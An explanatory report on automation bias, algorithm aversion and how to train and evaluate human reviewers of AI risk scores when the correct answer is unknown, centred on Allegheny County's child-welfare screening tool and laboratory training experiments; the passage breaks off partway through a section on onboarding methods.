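# Training people to review AI outputs when the right answer is unknown

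## What automation bias is and why missing answers matter

Organisations that use AI for consequential decisions usually have a person review the system's output before anyone acts on it. The reviewer can accept, change or reject the output. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how well people do this and have tried to improve it with training, warnings and changes of procedure. Much of that research used tasks with a correct answer that the experimenter knew, but many reviewers work on cases where nobody knows the correct answer.

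Suppose a neighbour calls the child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and says that the two children next door live in a filthy house and that their mother uses drugs. The call screener writes down the account, checks the names against the county's records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), a statistical model that uses administrative records to estimate how likely the children are to end up in serious trouble. The score is 16 on a scale from 1 to 20. The screener can now "screen in" the report, which sends an investigator to the family, or "screen it out", which closes it without an investigation. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County DHS using algorithm to assist in child welfare screening* (2017) describes such choices as life-altering and says that screeners often make them with little information. It lists allegations about unsanitary homes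 among the harder ones to gauge.

The county can either send an investigator or leave the family alone, so nobody will learn both what an investigator would find and how the children would fare without an investigation. The screener therefore takes the next call without knowing whether she was right to trust the score of 16.

### Relying on a machine too much or too little

The best-known worry about reviewers is that they will defer to the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which can lead people to favour its output even when other information contradicts it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a study of the Allegheny screeners, emphasises that this information was available and the person failed to notice or consider it. A screener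 who follows a misleading score therefore shows automation bias only if contrary evidence was available to her, for example in the call or the records.

The bias produces two kinds of error. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA, Skitka describes an omission error as failing to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. A hotline screener would make this error if she saw a score of 3 and closed the report, overlooking the caller's remark that a toddler is alone at night. A commission error is following a wrong directive without checking it against other information, or in spite of that information. A screener would make this error if she sent an investigator because of a score of 19 when the records in front of her showed that the earlier reports concerned a different family.

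Skitka's group measured both errors with 80 undergraduates in a simplified flight simulator. The students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended responses. The session contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them, and for another six it recommended a response that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told the aided students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate.

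Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 0.18. Aided students also obeyed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong directives. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none. The aided students estimated the aid's reliability at a little over 81 per cent when it was 94, so blind faith is a poor explanation for their errors.

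Students with the aid still did better overall, handling 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.68 for students without it. Skitka's averages work out to about eleven more correct responses with the aid on the 88 events where it worked, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. If the students' habits had stayed the same, the aid's overall benefit would have disappeared once it failed on roughly one event in five. Anyone can calculate this for the simulator because the experimenters planted the twelve failures and knew where they were.

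Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, conclude that automation bias occurs in both novices and experts, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. If the second conclusion held for every kind of reviewing, training would be of little use.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting an algorithm's advice when following it would give better results. In the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, and they knowingly gave up accuracy for some control over its output. Some preferred human judgement even when they had clear evidence that the algorithm predicted better.

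In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley, of the Catholic University of America and Honeywell, distinguished misuse of automation, meaning overreliance on it, from disuse, meaning its neglect or underuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused their navigation system by relying on it while the ship went off course for a day and then ran aground. Disuse occurred in paper mills, where operators who rejected automated controllers lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

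Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which become common when designers forget how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose that one case in a hundred is dangerous, and that an alarm catches every dangerous case but also goes off for 5 per cent of the safe ones. It will sound about six times in a hundred cases, about five of those will be false alarms, and the people who hear it will learn to ignore it. Parasuraman and Riley also use "abuse" to mean designers and managers automating a function without regard for how this affects the performance of the people who remain. Abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

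### Appropriate reliance as a two-by-two table

Researchers usually call a reviewer's reliance appropriate when she accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. This definition fits the experiment in *Bias in the Loop*, where 2,784 participants saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports and values that an AI had extracted from them. They either accepted each value or flagged it as incorrect. If the table gives 4,210 tonnes and the AI has extracted 4,120, a participant should flag the value. Each decision therefore has one of four outcomes, because the value is either correct or incorrect and the participant either accepts or flags it.

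| | Reviewer accepts the output | Reviewer rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **AI output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance (disuse, algorithm aversion) |
| **AI output is wrong** | Over-reliance (misuse, automation bias) | Appropriate reliance |

The table simplifies the terms it uses. It counts accepting a wrong output as over-reliance even if the reviewer could not have spotted the error, and one rejection of a correct output is weak evidence of aversion. Misuse and disuse describe a pattern of reliance relative to how well the automation performs, so establishing either requires observing many decisions.

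The two rows also need separate scores. If an aid is right 94 times in 100, a reviewer who accepts everything makes 94 appropriate decisions but catches none of the six errors. Her overall accuracy looks excellent, but an organisation that employs her to catch errors has gained nothing. To compute either score, someone must first sort the outputs into right and wrong, which requires ground truth, a correct answer known independently of both reviewer and model.

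### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County's Department of Human Services (DHS) introduced the AFST in August 2016. The tool can inform decisions on only some calls, because Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate allegations of physical or sexual abuse whatever a model predicts. Screeners have discretion over reports of neglect, truancy or parental drug use. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), these reports made up about 82 per cent of referrals in the period it studied after the tool's introduction.

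Before 2016, screeners had access to much of the same information but no practical way to digest it during a call. The county's records contain hundreds of data elements on the children and adults in a report, covering demographics, earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, adult and juvenile criminal justice, and behavioural health. The developers fitted the first model to nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool, Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), the model used more than 100 factors for each child. It combined them by logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the sum into a probability.

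The first version predicted how likely each child was to be placed outside the home within two years if the county screened the report in. It also predicted the likelihood of re-referral, which is another call to the hotline about the same child. The software converted each probability into a score from 1 to 20 by dividing the range of predicted risks into twentieths, so a score of 20 means that the child is in the top twentieth, not that the risk is 20 per cent. The screener saw only the highest score across both outcomes and all the children in the report.

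Suppose that one child has a placement score of 9 and a re-referral score of 16, and a sibling has scores of 14 and 12. The screener sees 16. She can't tell from that number that it belongs to the first child, or that it represents the risk of another phone call and has little to do with the risk of removal.

If any child in the report scored 18 or more for placement, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". The county could still decline to investigate, but the screener needed a supervisor's approval. A re-referral score of 19 did not trigger this rule. If the county did investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker saw the score.

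The tool has changed a good deal since then. The county introduced a second version in December 2018 (Allegheny County DHS, 2019) and has since moved to a third. The county dropped the re-referral model because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect, and the later versions predict only removal. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) also lists changes to the predictors, the policy and the modelling method.

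By April 2024, screeners no longer saw a number for every case (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). If the score is 18 to 20 and the household has at least one child under 16, they see a "high-risk protocol" label instead of the number, and the default decision is to screen in. If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is seven or older, they see a "low-risk protocol" label, and the default is to screen out. Supervisors can override either default and, according to the county, regularly do. Allegheny County DHS's page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use in late October 2026.

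### When nobody holds the answer

Reviewers could find the correct answer in the simulator's gauges and the companies' emissions tables. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that studies of automation bias have mostly used diagnostic tasks like these, in cockpits, clinics and control rooms, where people can in principle know the truth. Studies of algorithm aversion have more often used forecasts of things like sales or students' grades. No reviewer can remove the uncertainty in a forecast, but the actual sales and grades eventually become known, whichever forecast the person preferred.

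Hotline screeners get less feedback than that. A score of 16 expresses a probability, so one child's outcome can't confirm or refute it. The first version's placement score also assumed an investigation, so it can't be checked when a screener closes a report without one. When she does send an investigator, the visit itself may lead to the removal that the model predicted.

The model also predicts something different from what the screener must decide. On its current page, the county says the score estimates the likelihood of "harm" within two years, while in its 2024 account it says the model predicts whether a judge will order the child's removal. Removal is a proxy label, a recorded outcome used in place of the one people care about. Whether a family needs a visit this week also depends on what the caller said, how recently someone last investigated and how many investigators are free.

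A disagreement between screener and score is therefore hard to place in the table. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) drew on verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they seldom changed a decision to match a score. They said that the algorithm put too much weight on the past and ignored the context. This could be algorithm aversion, with the stated reasons serving as an excuse. It could equally be critical use, in which a reviewer weighs the prediction against information the model lacks. The transcripts show what the caseworkers thought of the scores, but an observer would also need to know whether the caseworkers or the scores were right to tell aversion from critical use.

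One way to handle missing answers is to treat the model's output as correct. According to the county's 2024 report, screeners working without the AFST sent investigators to nearly half of the cases at the bottom of the risk ranking and closed a quarter of those at the top. The risk ranking appears to be the model's own, and if so, these figures show only how often people and the model would have disagreed, not how often people were wrong. In *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022) object to the same practice in measures of how well workers decide with the tool's help. Using the model's predictive target as the standard assumes that workers should learn to act as the model would. A screener trained to that standard would lose marks whenever she corrected the model using information it didn't have.

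Researchers judge the usual remedies for automation bias and algorithm aversion by whether they increase appropriate reliance, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Researchers cannot measure this without ground truth. When the right answer is unknown, can training still teach reviewers when to follow the model and when to overrule it, and how could anyone tell that it had?

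## Theory: when a reviewer's disagreement can be scored as right or wrong

A screener who overrules a score can be right about the family and still look wrong in the county's data. She may know things the model does not, and the outcome the county records may not be the one she was trying to prevent. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) sets out these differences in a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The argument depends on four of the diagram's variables.

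| Symbol | Meaning | At the hotline |
|---|---|---|
| **X** | Information that the model uses | County records on earlier reports, benefits and court cases |
| **Z** | Information that only the reviewer has | What the neighbour says on the phone |
| **Y\*** | The outcome that the reviewer cares about | Whether a child will come to serious harm if nobody steps in |
| **Y** | The proxy label that the model predicts | Whether a judge orders the child's removal within two years |

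The asterisk marks an outcome that nobody observes directly. The model uses only X, while the screener can combine X with Z. In practice, she misses the parts of X that she has no time to read during a call.

The diagram also includes the decision, and in many real uses an arrow runs from the decision to the outcome. For example, an investigation can change what happens to a child. Guerdan and colleagues contrast such cases with an experiment in which people estimated how many jellybeans there were with an algorithm's help. Guesses don't change the number of jellybeans, so an experimenter can score every guess against it.

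### Five ways a label can mislead

Guerdan and colleagues use "target variable bias" as an umbrella term for systematic differences between the outcome people care about and the label in the data. They describe five sources of it.

Outcome measurement error means that Y departs systematically from Y\*. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their data record rearrests, and police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same conduct. In healthcare, Obermeyer and colleagues traced racial disparities in access to care to a model that used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. A sick patient who can't get treatment costs little, so such a model rates her as healthy. Predicting the proxy more accurately doesn't solve this problem. The Oracle Test is a thought experiment about which concerns would remain if a model predicted the proxy perfectly. For example,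 a screener with a perfect forecast of removals would still not know which of the other children were going hungry.

Measurement error can affect any task, but the other four biases arise only when the decision affects the outcome.

Intervention effects appear when past help changed the outcomes the model learned from. For example, a school may want to predict which pupils will fail without tutoring, but have records only from years when it tutored the weakest ones. Many of those pupils passed because of the tutoring, so the model predicts that pupils like them are unlikely to fail. Coston and colleagues showed that models built this way underestimate the risk for high-risk people who would respond best to help.

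Selective labels are outcomes that become visible only after one of the possible decisions. A court can observe whether a released defendant commits a new crime, but not whether a jailed one would have. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on judicial decisions, describes the temptation to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded characteristics. The assumption fails if judges jailed people because of something they noticed in court that nobody recorded.

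Selection bias arises when outcomes are missing more often for some kinds of people than for others. If judges have mostly denied bail to one group, the data contain few released members of that group, so a model trained on the data predicts that group's behaviour less well than other people's.

Confounding occurs when something absent from the data influenced both the decision and the outcome. Doctors may give a drug mainly to patients who look gravely ill, and those patients may also die more often. If the records don't show how ill the patients looked, the drug will appear to cause deaths. Standard methods of causal inference can't fully correct for an unrecorded cause. In a task like counting jellybeans, unrecorded information doesn't create this bias, and people can use it to improve on the model.

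Few experiments had studied any of this by 2023. Guerdan and colleagues examined 72 studies of people making decisions with the help of predictions. Of these, 66 were designed on the assumption that the label was the outcome of interest, that person and model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. In two of the other six, people had information about houses that a price model lacked. Two dealt with things that judges weigh besides risk, one with disagreement over which online comments are toxic, and one with selection bias in hiring. None varied how decisions affected outcomes or combined several biases. Guerdan and colleagues also found no experiment on how to tell warranted scepticism about a misaligned model from algorithm aversion.

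### A sound override of a correct prediction

A numerical example shows why the distinction is hard to draw. Suppose a model reports risk as a percentage instead of using the AFST's scores from 1 to 20. It correctly gives a family a 10 per cent risk, meaning that among 1,000 families with the same X, 100 have a child who will come to serious harm if nobody steps in. The county's policy is to investigate when the risk exceeds 30 per cent, so the model's figure is a reason to close the report.

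The caller then mentions that the children have been asking neighbours for food. Among families like this one, callers report such requests in 60 per cent of the harmful cases (60 of 100) and 5 per cent of the harmless ones (45 of 900). Of these 105 families, 60 have a child in danger, so the risk is about 57 per cent.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. The odds of harm before the remark are 1:9. The remark is twelve times as common in harmful cases as in harmless ones (60 ÷ 5), so the odds become 12:9. The probability of harm is therefore 12 ÷ 21, or about 57 per cent.

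The screener should send an investigator, although the model made no mistake. Its 10 per cent is the correct risk for the 1,000 families that share the same records, and her 57 per cent is correct for the 105 of them whose neighbours also mention food. The risk for the other 895 is about 4.5 per cent, so asking about food is useful even when the screener hears nothing worrying. The usual two-by-two table of reliance would misclassify her override as under-reliance, because she rejected a correct output.

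*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) covers the general situation in which experts can distinguish cases that "look the same" to an algorithm. The researchers found that algorithms often predicted better than people on average, but that human judgement could still improve predictions for particular cases, which the researchers could identify in advance.

The override is sound only if the screener has the two percentages roughly right. If callers mentioned food in 30 per cent of the harmless cases, the remark would only double the odds, to 2:9, or a risk of 18 per cent, and she should close the report. She would also make a mistake if the county's records already reflected the family's trouble with food, because she would be counting the same evidence twice.

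### How feedback on a proxy can train out good judgement

The screener overrides the model and an investigator visits. He finds empty cupboards, arranges food aid and childcare, and leaves the children with their mother. Two years later, no judge has ordered the children removed. The county's data show a low predicted risk, an override and no removal, so anyone who uses removal as the label will count the override as an error.

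The label is misleading here because removal is a poor measure of hunger (measurement error) and because the visit may have prevented the harm (an intervention effect). Even a perfect record of Y\* would not show whether the decision to visit was sound, because it was just as sound in the 43 of every 100 such cases where no harm would have followed as in the other 57.

Suppose the county builds a training course from old cases. Trainees read a report, see the model's prediction, decide, and learn at once whether they were "correct". The course includes all 105 families with the remark about food, every one of which got help at home, so none of the children was removed. The course therefore marks a trainee wrong each time she overrides the model on one of these families and right each time she accepts its prediction.

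The feedback teaches her that the remark about food doesn't matter, which is true if the task is to predict removals. Her score for appropriate reliance on these cases rises from zero to 100 per cent, and the county may conclude that she has overcome her algorithm aversion. If she applies the lesson to the next 105 calls of this kind, she will leave 60 endangered children without a visit.

The example is extreme, but a better proxy might not fix the problem. If 12 of the 60 harmful cases had ended in removal, an override would still have been marked wrong 93 times out of 105. A trainee who kept count would put the risk at about 11 per cent and conclude that the model's estimate of 10 per cent had been nearly right.

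Feedback on a proxy can also reward bad overrides. A visit from investigators can itself lead to a removal, so a screener who sends them too readily may see some of her decisions confirmed by removals that would not otherwise have happened.

Such feedback can still show trainees how often the model predicts removals correctly, and for which families it predicts them badly. The danger is in using it to grade the decision to override. Trainees may also resist the lesson if they believe the label is poor, so the arithmetic shows what the feedback rewards, but not how much of it real trainees would learn.

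### What an observer can judge without the outcome

Some of a reviewer's failures can be detected without knowing what happened to the child. A recording of the call shows whether the neighbour mentioned food, and the screener's notes or a conversation with her may show whether she noticed. The county's computer system could log whether she opened the family's file. Whether the earlier reports in that file concern a different family is also a factual question that doesn't depend on what later happens to the children.

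Reviewers can therefore still be faulted for omission, inattention and failure to look. A screener who sees a low score and doesn't notice the remark about food has overlooked available information, as the definition of automation bias requires. This is an error whether or not the child later comes to harm.

How she weighs the information is harder to judge. She may note the remark about food and still close the report because she thinks children often ask neighbours for snacks. Another screener may overrule the model because of the remark, or because she dislikes computers and would have overruled it anyway. The override looks the same in the county's data either way. Even if she gives the remark as her reason, an observer needs to know how common such remarks are in harmful and harmless cases before calling the override sound. So an observer can't establish disuse from one override or misuse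 from one acceptance.

Earlier researchers could use these labels more freely because, as De-Arteaga and colleagues observe, they studied automation bias mostly in diagnosis and algorithm aversion mostly in forecasting. In a diagnostic task, a person who follows a wrong alarm despite a gauge that contradicts it makes a mistake that can be identified in that particular case, without waiting for the outcome.

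Rejecting an algorithm's forecast is a mistake only if the algorithm tends to predict better than the person in cases of that kind. Dietvorst and colleagues could establish this in the laboratory experiment that popularised the term "algorithm aversion". Participants predicted how well MBA students would do, using the same fixed list of facts about each applicant as the statistical model, and the experimenters had a measure of the students' success. A participant who rejected the better forecaster had no private knowledge to justify it. But a screener listening to a caller has private knowledge, and there is no agreed measure of her success.

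### Measuring reliance by expected payoff

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance even where the right answers are known. They point to experiments in which people using an AI do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. These people evidently should have followed the AI more often. But when researchers sort the decisions by whether the AI was correct, most of the loss comes from accepting its wrong advice, so the same people appear to rely on it too much.

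Guo and colleagues start from a person who forms her own answer, sees the AI's answer and then chooses between them. They define her reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when the two differ:

γ = Pr(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ her own answer)

The appropriate level of reliance on the AI is that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information as the reviewer, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and always picks the one with the higher expected payoff. Guo and colleagues compare real people with this ideal and with the better of two blanket rules, always following the AI or never following it.

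In a hypothetical set of 100 yes-or-no questions, a reviewer and an AI disagree on every question, so exactly one of them is right. The AI is right 90 per cent of the time in 60 of the cases and 20 per cent of the time in the other 40, and an expert could tell the two groups apart.

| How the 100 disagreements are settled | Expected correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Always follow the reviewer's own answer | 38 |
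| Always follow the AI | 62 |
| Ideal choice, which follows the AI in 60 cases | 86 |
| Best possible choice if one must follow the AI in 70 cases | 80 |
| A real reviewer who follows the AI in 70 cases | 65 |

The ideal choice gains 24 correct decisions over the better blanket rule, and Guo and colleagues measure losses as a share of this gain. The real reviewer makes 21 fewer correct decisions than the ideal. She loses six of these by following the AI in ten too many cases, so her "reliance loss" is 6 ÷ 24, or 25 per cent. She loses the other 15 by following it in the wrong cases, so her "discrimination loss" is 15 ÷ 24, or 62.5 per cent. A reviewer who followed the AI in 60 cases picked at random would have no reliance loss, but she would make only about 52 correct decisions, fewer than if she had followed it every time.

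The distinction between reliance loss and discrimination loss changes what training should aim at. Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission questions with an AI's help, and suspected that its explanations had made people over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this caused little of their loss. Most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. Teaching these people only to trust the AI less would have left most of their errors in place. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues on predicting re-arrest, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had less reliance loss but slightly more discrimination loss.

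The measure suits the hotline in one respect, because it scores a choice by its expected payoff. If the calculation included the remark about food, the screener's override would count as right in all 105 cases, including the 45 in which no harm would have followed.

The hotline lacks several of the inputs, although the county could supply some. Screeners could record their own decisions before they see the score, and a cut-off could turn each score into a recommendation. The county could also choose a scoring rule that sets how much worse it is to miss an endangered child than to visit a family needlessly. The 30 per cent threshold in the example implies a rule under which one missed child counts as much as about 2.3 needless visits.

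The county could calculate the reliance level immediately from the screeners' own answers and the model's recommendations, since the formula doesn't include the outcome. It might find, for example, that screeners adopt the model's recommendation in 40 per cent of disagreements. But it would need the ground truth to work out how often each side was right, and therefore whether 40 per cent is too high or too low. Both losses also depend on the ground truth.

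Even if the truth were known, the calculation would capture Z imperfectly. It uses only the recorded features and the two answers, so the caller's remark affects it only through the screener's first answer. The framework also assumes that the final decision matches one of the two answers, but people who estimate a quantity often choose a value between them.

### "I know something the model does not"

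If a caller's remark can justify overruling a correct prediction, a reviewer may seem able to defend any override by citing private knowledge. *The Value of Context* (2024) discusses a related argument that algorithms shouldn't replace experts because there are always more circumstances that might matter than a model has inputs. A screener can therefore always cite one that the model doesn't include.

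This defence is very hard to defeat for a single decision. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) shows that, without further assumptions, it succeeds even for a long record of decisions. The result concerns a decision-maker who has private knowledge and whose preferences the researcher can't see. If any characteristic of a case might affect those preferences, or if the unobserved outcomes might have taken any value, then every pattern of choices is reasonable under some combination of preferences and private knowledge.

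Two assumptions make the defence testable. First, the researcher must assume that some characteristics matter only for what they reveal about risk. For instance, a judge may care about missed court dates only because they help predict whether a defendant will miss another. Second, the researcher needs limits on what the unobserved outcomes could have been. In New York City, defendants came before stricter or more lenient judges more or less by chance, so the researcher can use the behaviour of people released by lenient judges to limit how badly those detained by strict judges could have behaved if released.

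A judge might release defendants with one kind of record, 40 per cent of whom then fail to appear in court, and detain defendants with another kind, of whom at most 25 per cent would have failed to appear. If the difference in records matters to her only as a sign of risk, no private knowledge can justify both choices. Rambachan found contradictions of this kind for at least 20 per cent of the New York judges. However, a judge can also fail this test if she cares about something that the researcher assumed she did not.

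*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) tests whether experts' decisions contain any useful information that is absent from X. A researcher pairs cases whose recorded features are nearly identical, then tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the experts' two decisions. The researcher repeats this many times and counts how often the shuffled decisions match the outcomes at least as well as the real ones did. If this rarely happens, the experts were probably using relevant information that X did not contain.

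At the hotline, a researcher would pair families with the same records, where the screener had thought only one family in each pair dangerous. If harm came more often to the families she had singled out, that would support her claim to know something beyond the records. Equal rates of harm would suggest that her extra information had added only noise.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors, but the test gave strong evidence that they were using valuable information that the score lacked. A model that is more accurate on average may therefore still lack useful information that the people who overrule it have. The test evaluates the doctors' decisions as a whole, so it can't show whether any particular override was right.

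The hospital data also included a retrospective judgement of whether each patient should have been admitted. A county that ran the test with removal as the outcome could get a badly wrong result. In the example where none of the 105 families had a child removed, the screener's knowledge about food would appear worthless.

A reviewer's private knowledge therefore can't justify every pattern of overrides, but both tests need outcomes, and selective labels leave many outcomes unobserved. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) addressed part of this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a study of risk scores for bail. They randomised which cases came with the AI's advice and compared error rates between cases with and without it. The method depends on a cancellation that is easiest to see with invented numbers.

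Suppose a county randomly assigns 1,000 calls to be handled with the score and 1,000 without it, and leaves 500 families alone in each group. A child is later injured in 40 of those 500 families without the score and in 25 with it, so the county misses 15 fewer injuries when it has the score. It also leaves alone 15 more families who are fine without a visit, 475 rather than 460. Random assignment makes the total number of such families about the same in both groups, so the county must also have made about 15 fewer needless visits. Errors have fallen by about 30 per 1,000 calls, although nobody knows how many needless visits there were in either group.

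The method works only if the score affects families solely through the decision. If training met the same condition, a county could randomly route calls to trained and untrained screeners and estimate how much the training changed their error rate. The county would still have to choose an outcome that it records even for families nobody visits. It might use injuries treated in hospital, but these are also a proxy, and they would miss most of the children who were asking the neighbours for food.

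## Experiments with known answers: training, warnings and forced reflection

A county that tested its screeners' training on live calls would have to score the screeners against a proxy such as hospital injuries. Laboratory researchers don't need a proxy because they use tasks whose answers they already know. They also decide in advance when the machine will be wrong, so they can count how many wrong outputs people accept with and without a remedy. Some remedies train reviewers before they start work, and others change what reviewers have to do on each case.

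### Letting trainees see the machine fail

Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology used a simulated spacecraft life-support system to test training. The system keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within set limits until a valve leaks or a sensor breaks. An automated aid then raises an alarm, names the fault and recommends a repair. The operator can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each reading appears only when she clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds. The log of clicks therefore shows how thoroughly she checked. The psychologists call insufficient checking "complacency".

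In the group's first experiments, the aid gave some trainees false diagnoses during practice, while others were only told that it might fail. The trainees who had seen false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not look at the readings any more often while the aid was silent. Complacency fell but did not disappear. In one of these experiments, 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis when the aid later gave one (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*).

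In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested the reverse case, in which trainees use an aid that misses faults. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who ignored the instructions. On the first day, the students practised finding and managing faults by hand. On the second, they were all told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then missed two of the ten faults in the training session, and the experimenter told them which faults they had caught. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly throughout training.

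The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled most of them correctly, but it missed the tenth and thirteenth and misdiagnosed the last. Among students who had only been warned, 80 per cent failed to notice the tenth fault in time, compared with 18 per cent of those who had experienced the aid failing in training. Earlier in the session, the students trained with failures had also looked at more readings while the aid was silent, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

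The training had no effect on the false diagnosis. About 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost equal proportions in the two groups. Bahner and colleagues conclude that a course should include failures of every function that people will rely on. Otherwise, a reviewer who has learned to question a model's warnings may still assume that nothing is wrong when it gives none.

The students who had only received a warning had nearly caught up by the thirteenth fault, which 22 per cent of them overlooked, against 18 per cent of the others. One failure during the test had apparently taught them what the others had learned in training. They could learn from it because an unreported fault in the simulator eventually pushes the oxygen or pressure visibly out of range, whereas a hotline screener who wrongly closes a report may never find out.

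*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports a larger test of false diagnoses with 88 engineering students. All had passed an exam in finding faults without the aid, and all were told that the aid was reliable but imperfect and that they should always cross-check it. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave every student a wrong diagnosis after either 5 or 20 correct ones.

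Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis (20.4 per cent), compared with two of the 44 who had seen one failure (4.5 per cent). The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference. In the longer sessions, students who had seen an early failure looked at 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, and the others looked at 92.0 per cent.

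The experiment also showed that checking is not always enough. The program stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and the experimenters asked her what she had looked at and what it had shown. Of the eleven students who followed the wrong advice, six had skipped some of the necessary readings and five had opened them all. Four of these five seem not to have properly taken in what they saw, and the other apparently knew of the contradiction but sided with the aid anyway. Similarly, a log at the hotline could confirm that a screener had opened the family's file, but not that she had understood it.

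Everyone in these two experiments received a warning, so neither measures how much a warning helps compared with no warning. Among the students who had been warned but had never seen the aid fail, most were still unprepared when it stayed silent in Bahner's test, and about a fifth still accepted the false diagnosis in Reichenbach's.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review that Manzey also co-wrote, concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. The Berlin results fit that conclusion if "prevent" means "eliminate", because some students who had experienced failures still followed wrong advice. But a fall from 20.4 to 4.5 per cent is a large improvement, and the training worked under conditions in which people tend to check too little. The review associates complacency with doing several tasks at once, and the Berlin students had to record carbon dioxide levels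 every minute and respond to a flashing icon while they supervised the system.

### Teaching people where a model errs

Seeing a machine fail can make people check it more, but they don't learn which outputs to doubt. Other researchers have tried to teach this directly through "onboarding", a short course people take before they start working with a particular model.

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) assumes that people learn about a model from examples. Faced with a new case, a person remembers similar ones and does what would have worked in them. If she remembers nothing similar, she falls back on her old habits. The right set of examples should correct those habits where they do the most harm.

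The method starts with cases whose correct answers are known. For each case, a computer program works out whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. It then evaluates each case as a possible lesson, including how widely a learner might apply it to similar cases, and picks the lesson that would prevent the most errors. It picks each further lesson in the same way, treating the earlier ones as already learned. Mozannar and colleagues proved that this procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the improvement possible with the best set of lessons of the same size. The proof assumes that people learn as modelled and that they extend each lesson only to cases where the same choice is best.

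To see whether real people learn this way, the researchers recruited 150 online workers, 50 for each of three conditions, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. The researchers had sorted the questions into 11 topics and made a simulated AI always right on some topics and always wrong on others, so they knew what the correct lessons were. For example, "the AI is good at questions about musicians" might be correct, while "the AI is good at people" would be too broad.

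Workers in the teaching condition went through nine lessons. In each, they answered a question, saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, looked at two contrasting examples and wrote down a rule about when to trust the AI. They then got 15 new questions without feedback. The AI was wrong on eight of them. For each question, workers could answer it themselves or press a button to let the AI answer, without knowing what its answer would be.

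The teaching produced no overall gain. Taught workers scored 58.2 out of 100 and untaught workers 57.6 on how closely the words of their answers matched those of the correct ones. The comparison somewhat favored the untaught workers, because they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. The taught workers did better on the questions they chose to answer themselves (67.6 against 57.6), but worse on those they handed to the AI (50.7 against 57.8).

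Of the 50 taught workers, 25 wrote down the right rules. They scored 62.8, while those who drew the wrong lessons scored 53.5. This suggests that accurate lessons help, but people who write accurate rules may also be more careful readers who would have scored higher without any course. Even the workers with the right rules often failed to follow them. In the third condition, where an existing method chose the examples and workers got less help generalising from them, only 14 of 50 found the right rules.

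Since so many people had misread the examples, the next version of the method supplied the rules itself. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, also measured how people already used the AI, so that the lessons could concentrate on their mistakes. The value of a lesson about a group of similar cases is

gain = errors under people's present habits − errors if they followed the rule.

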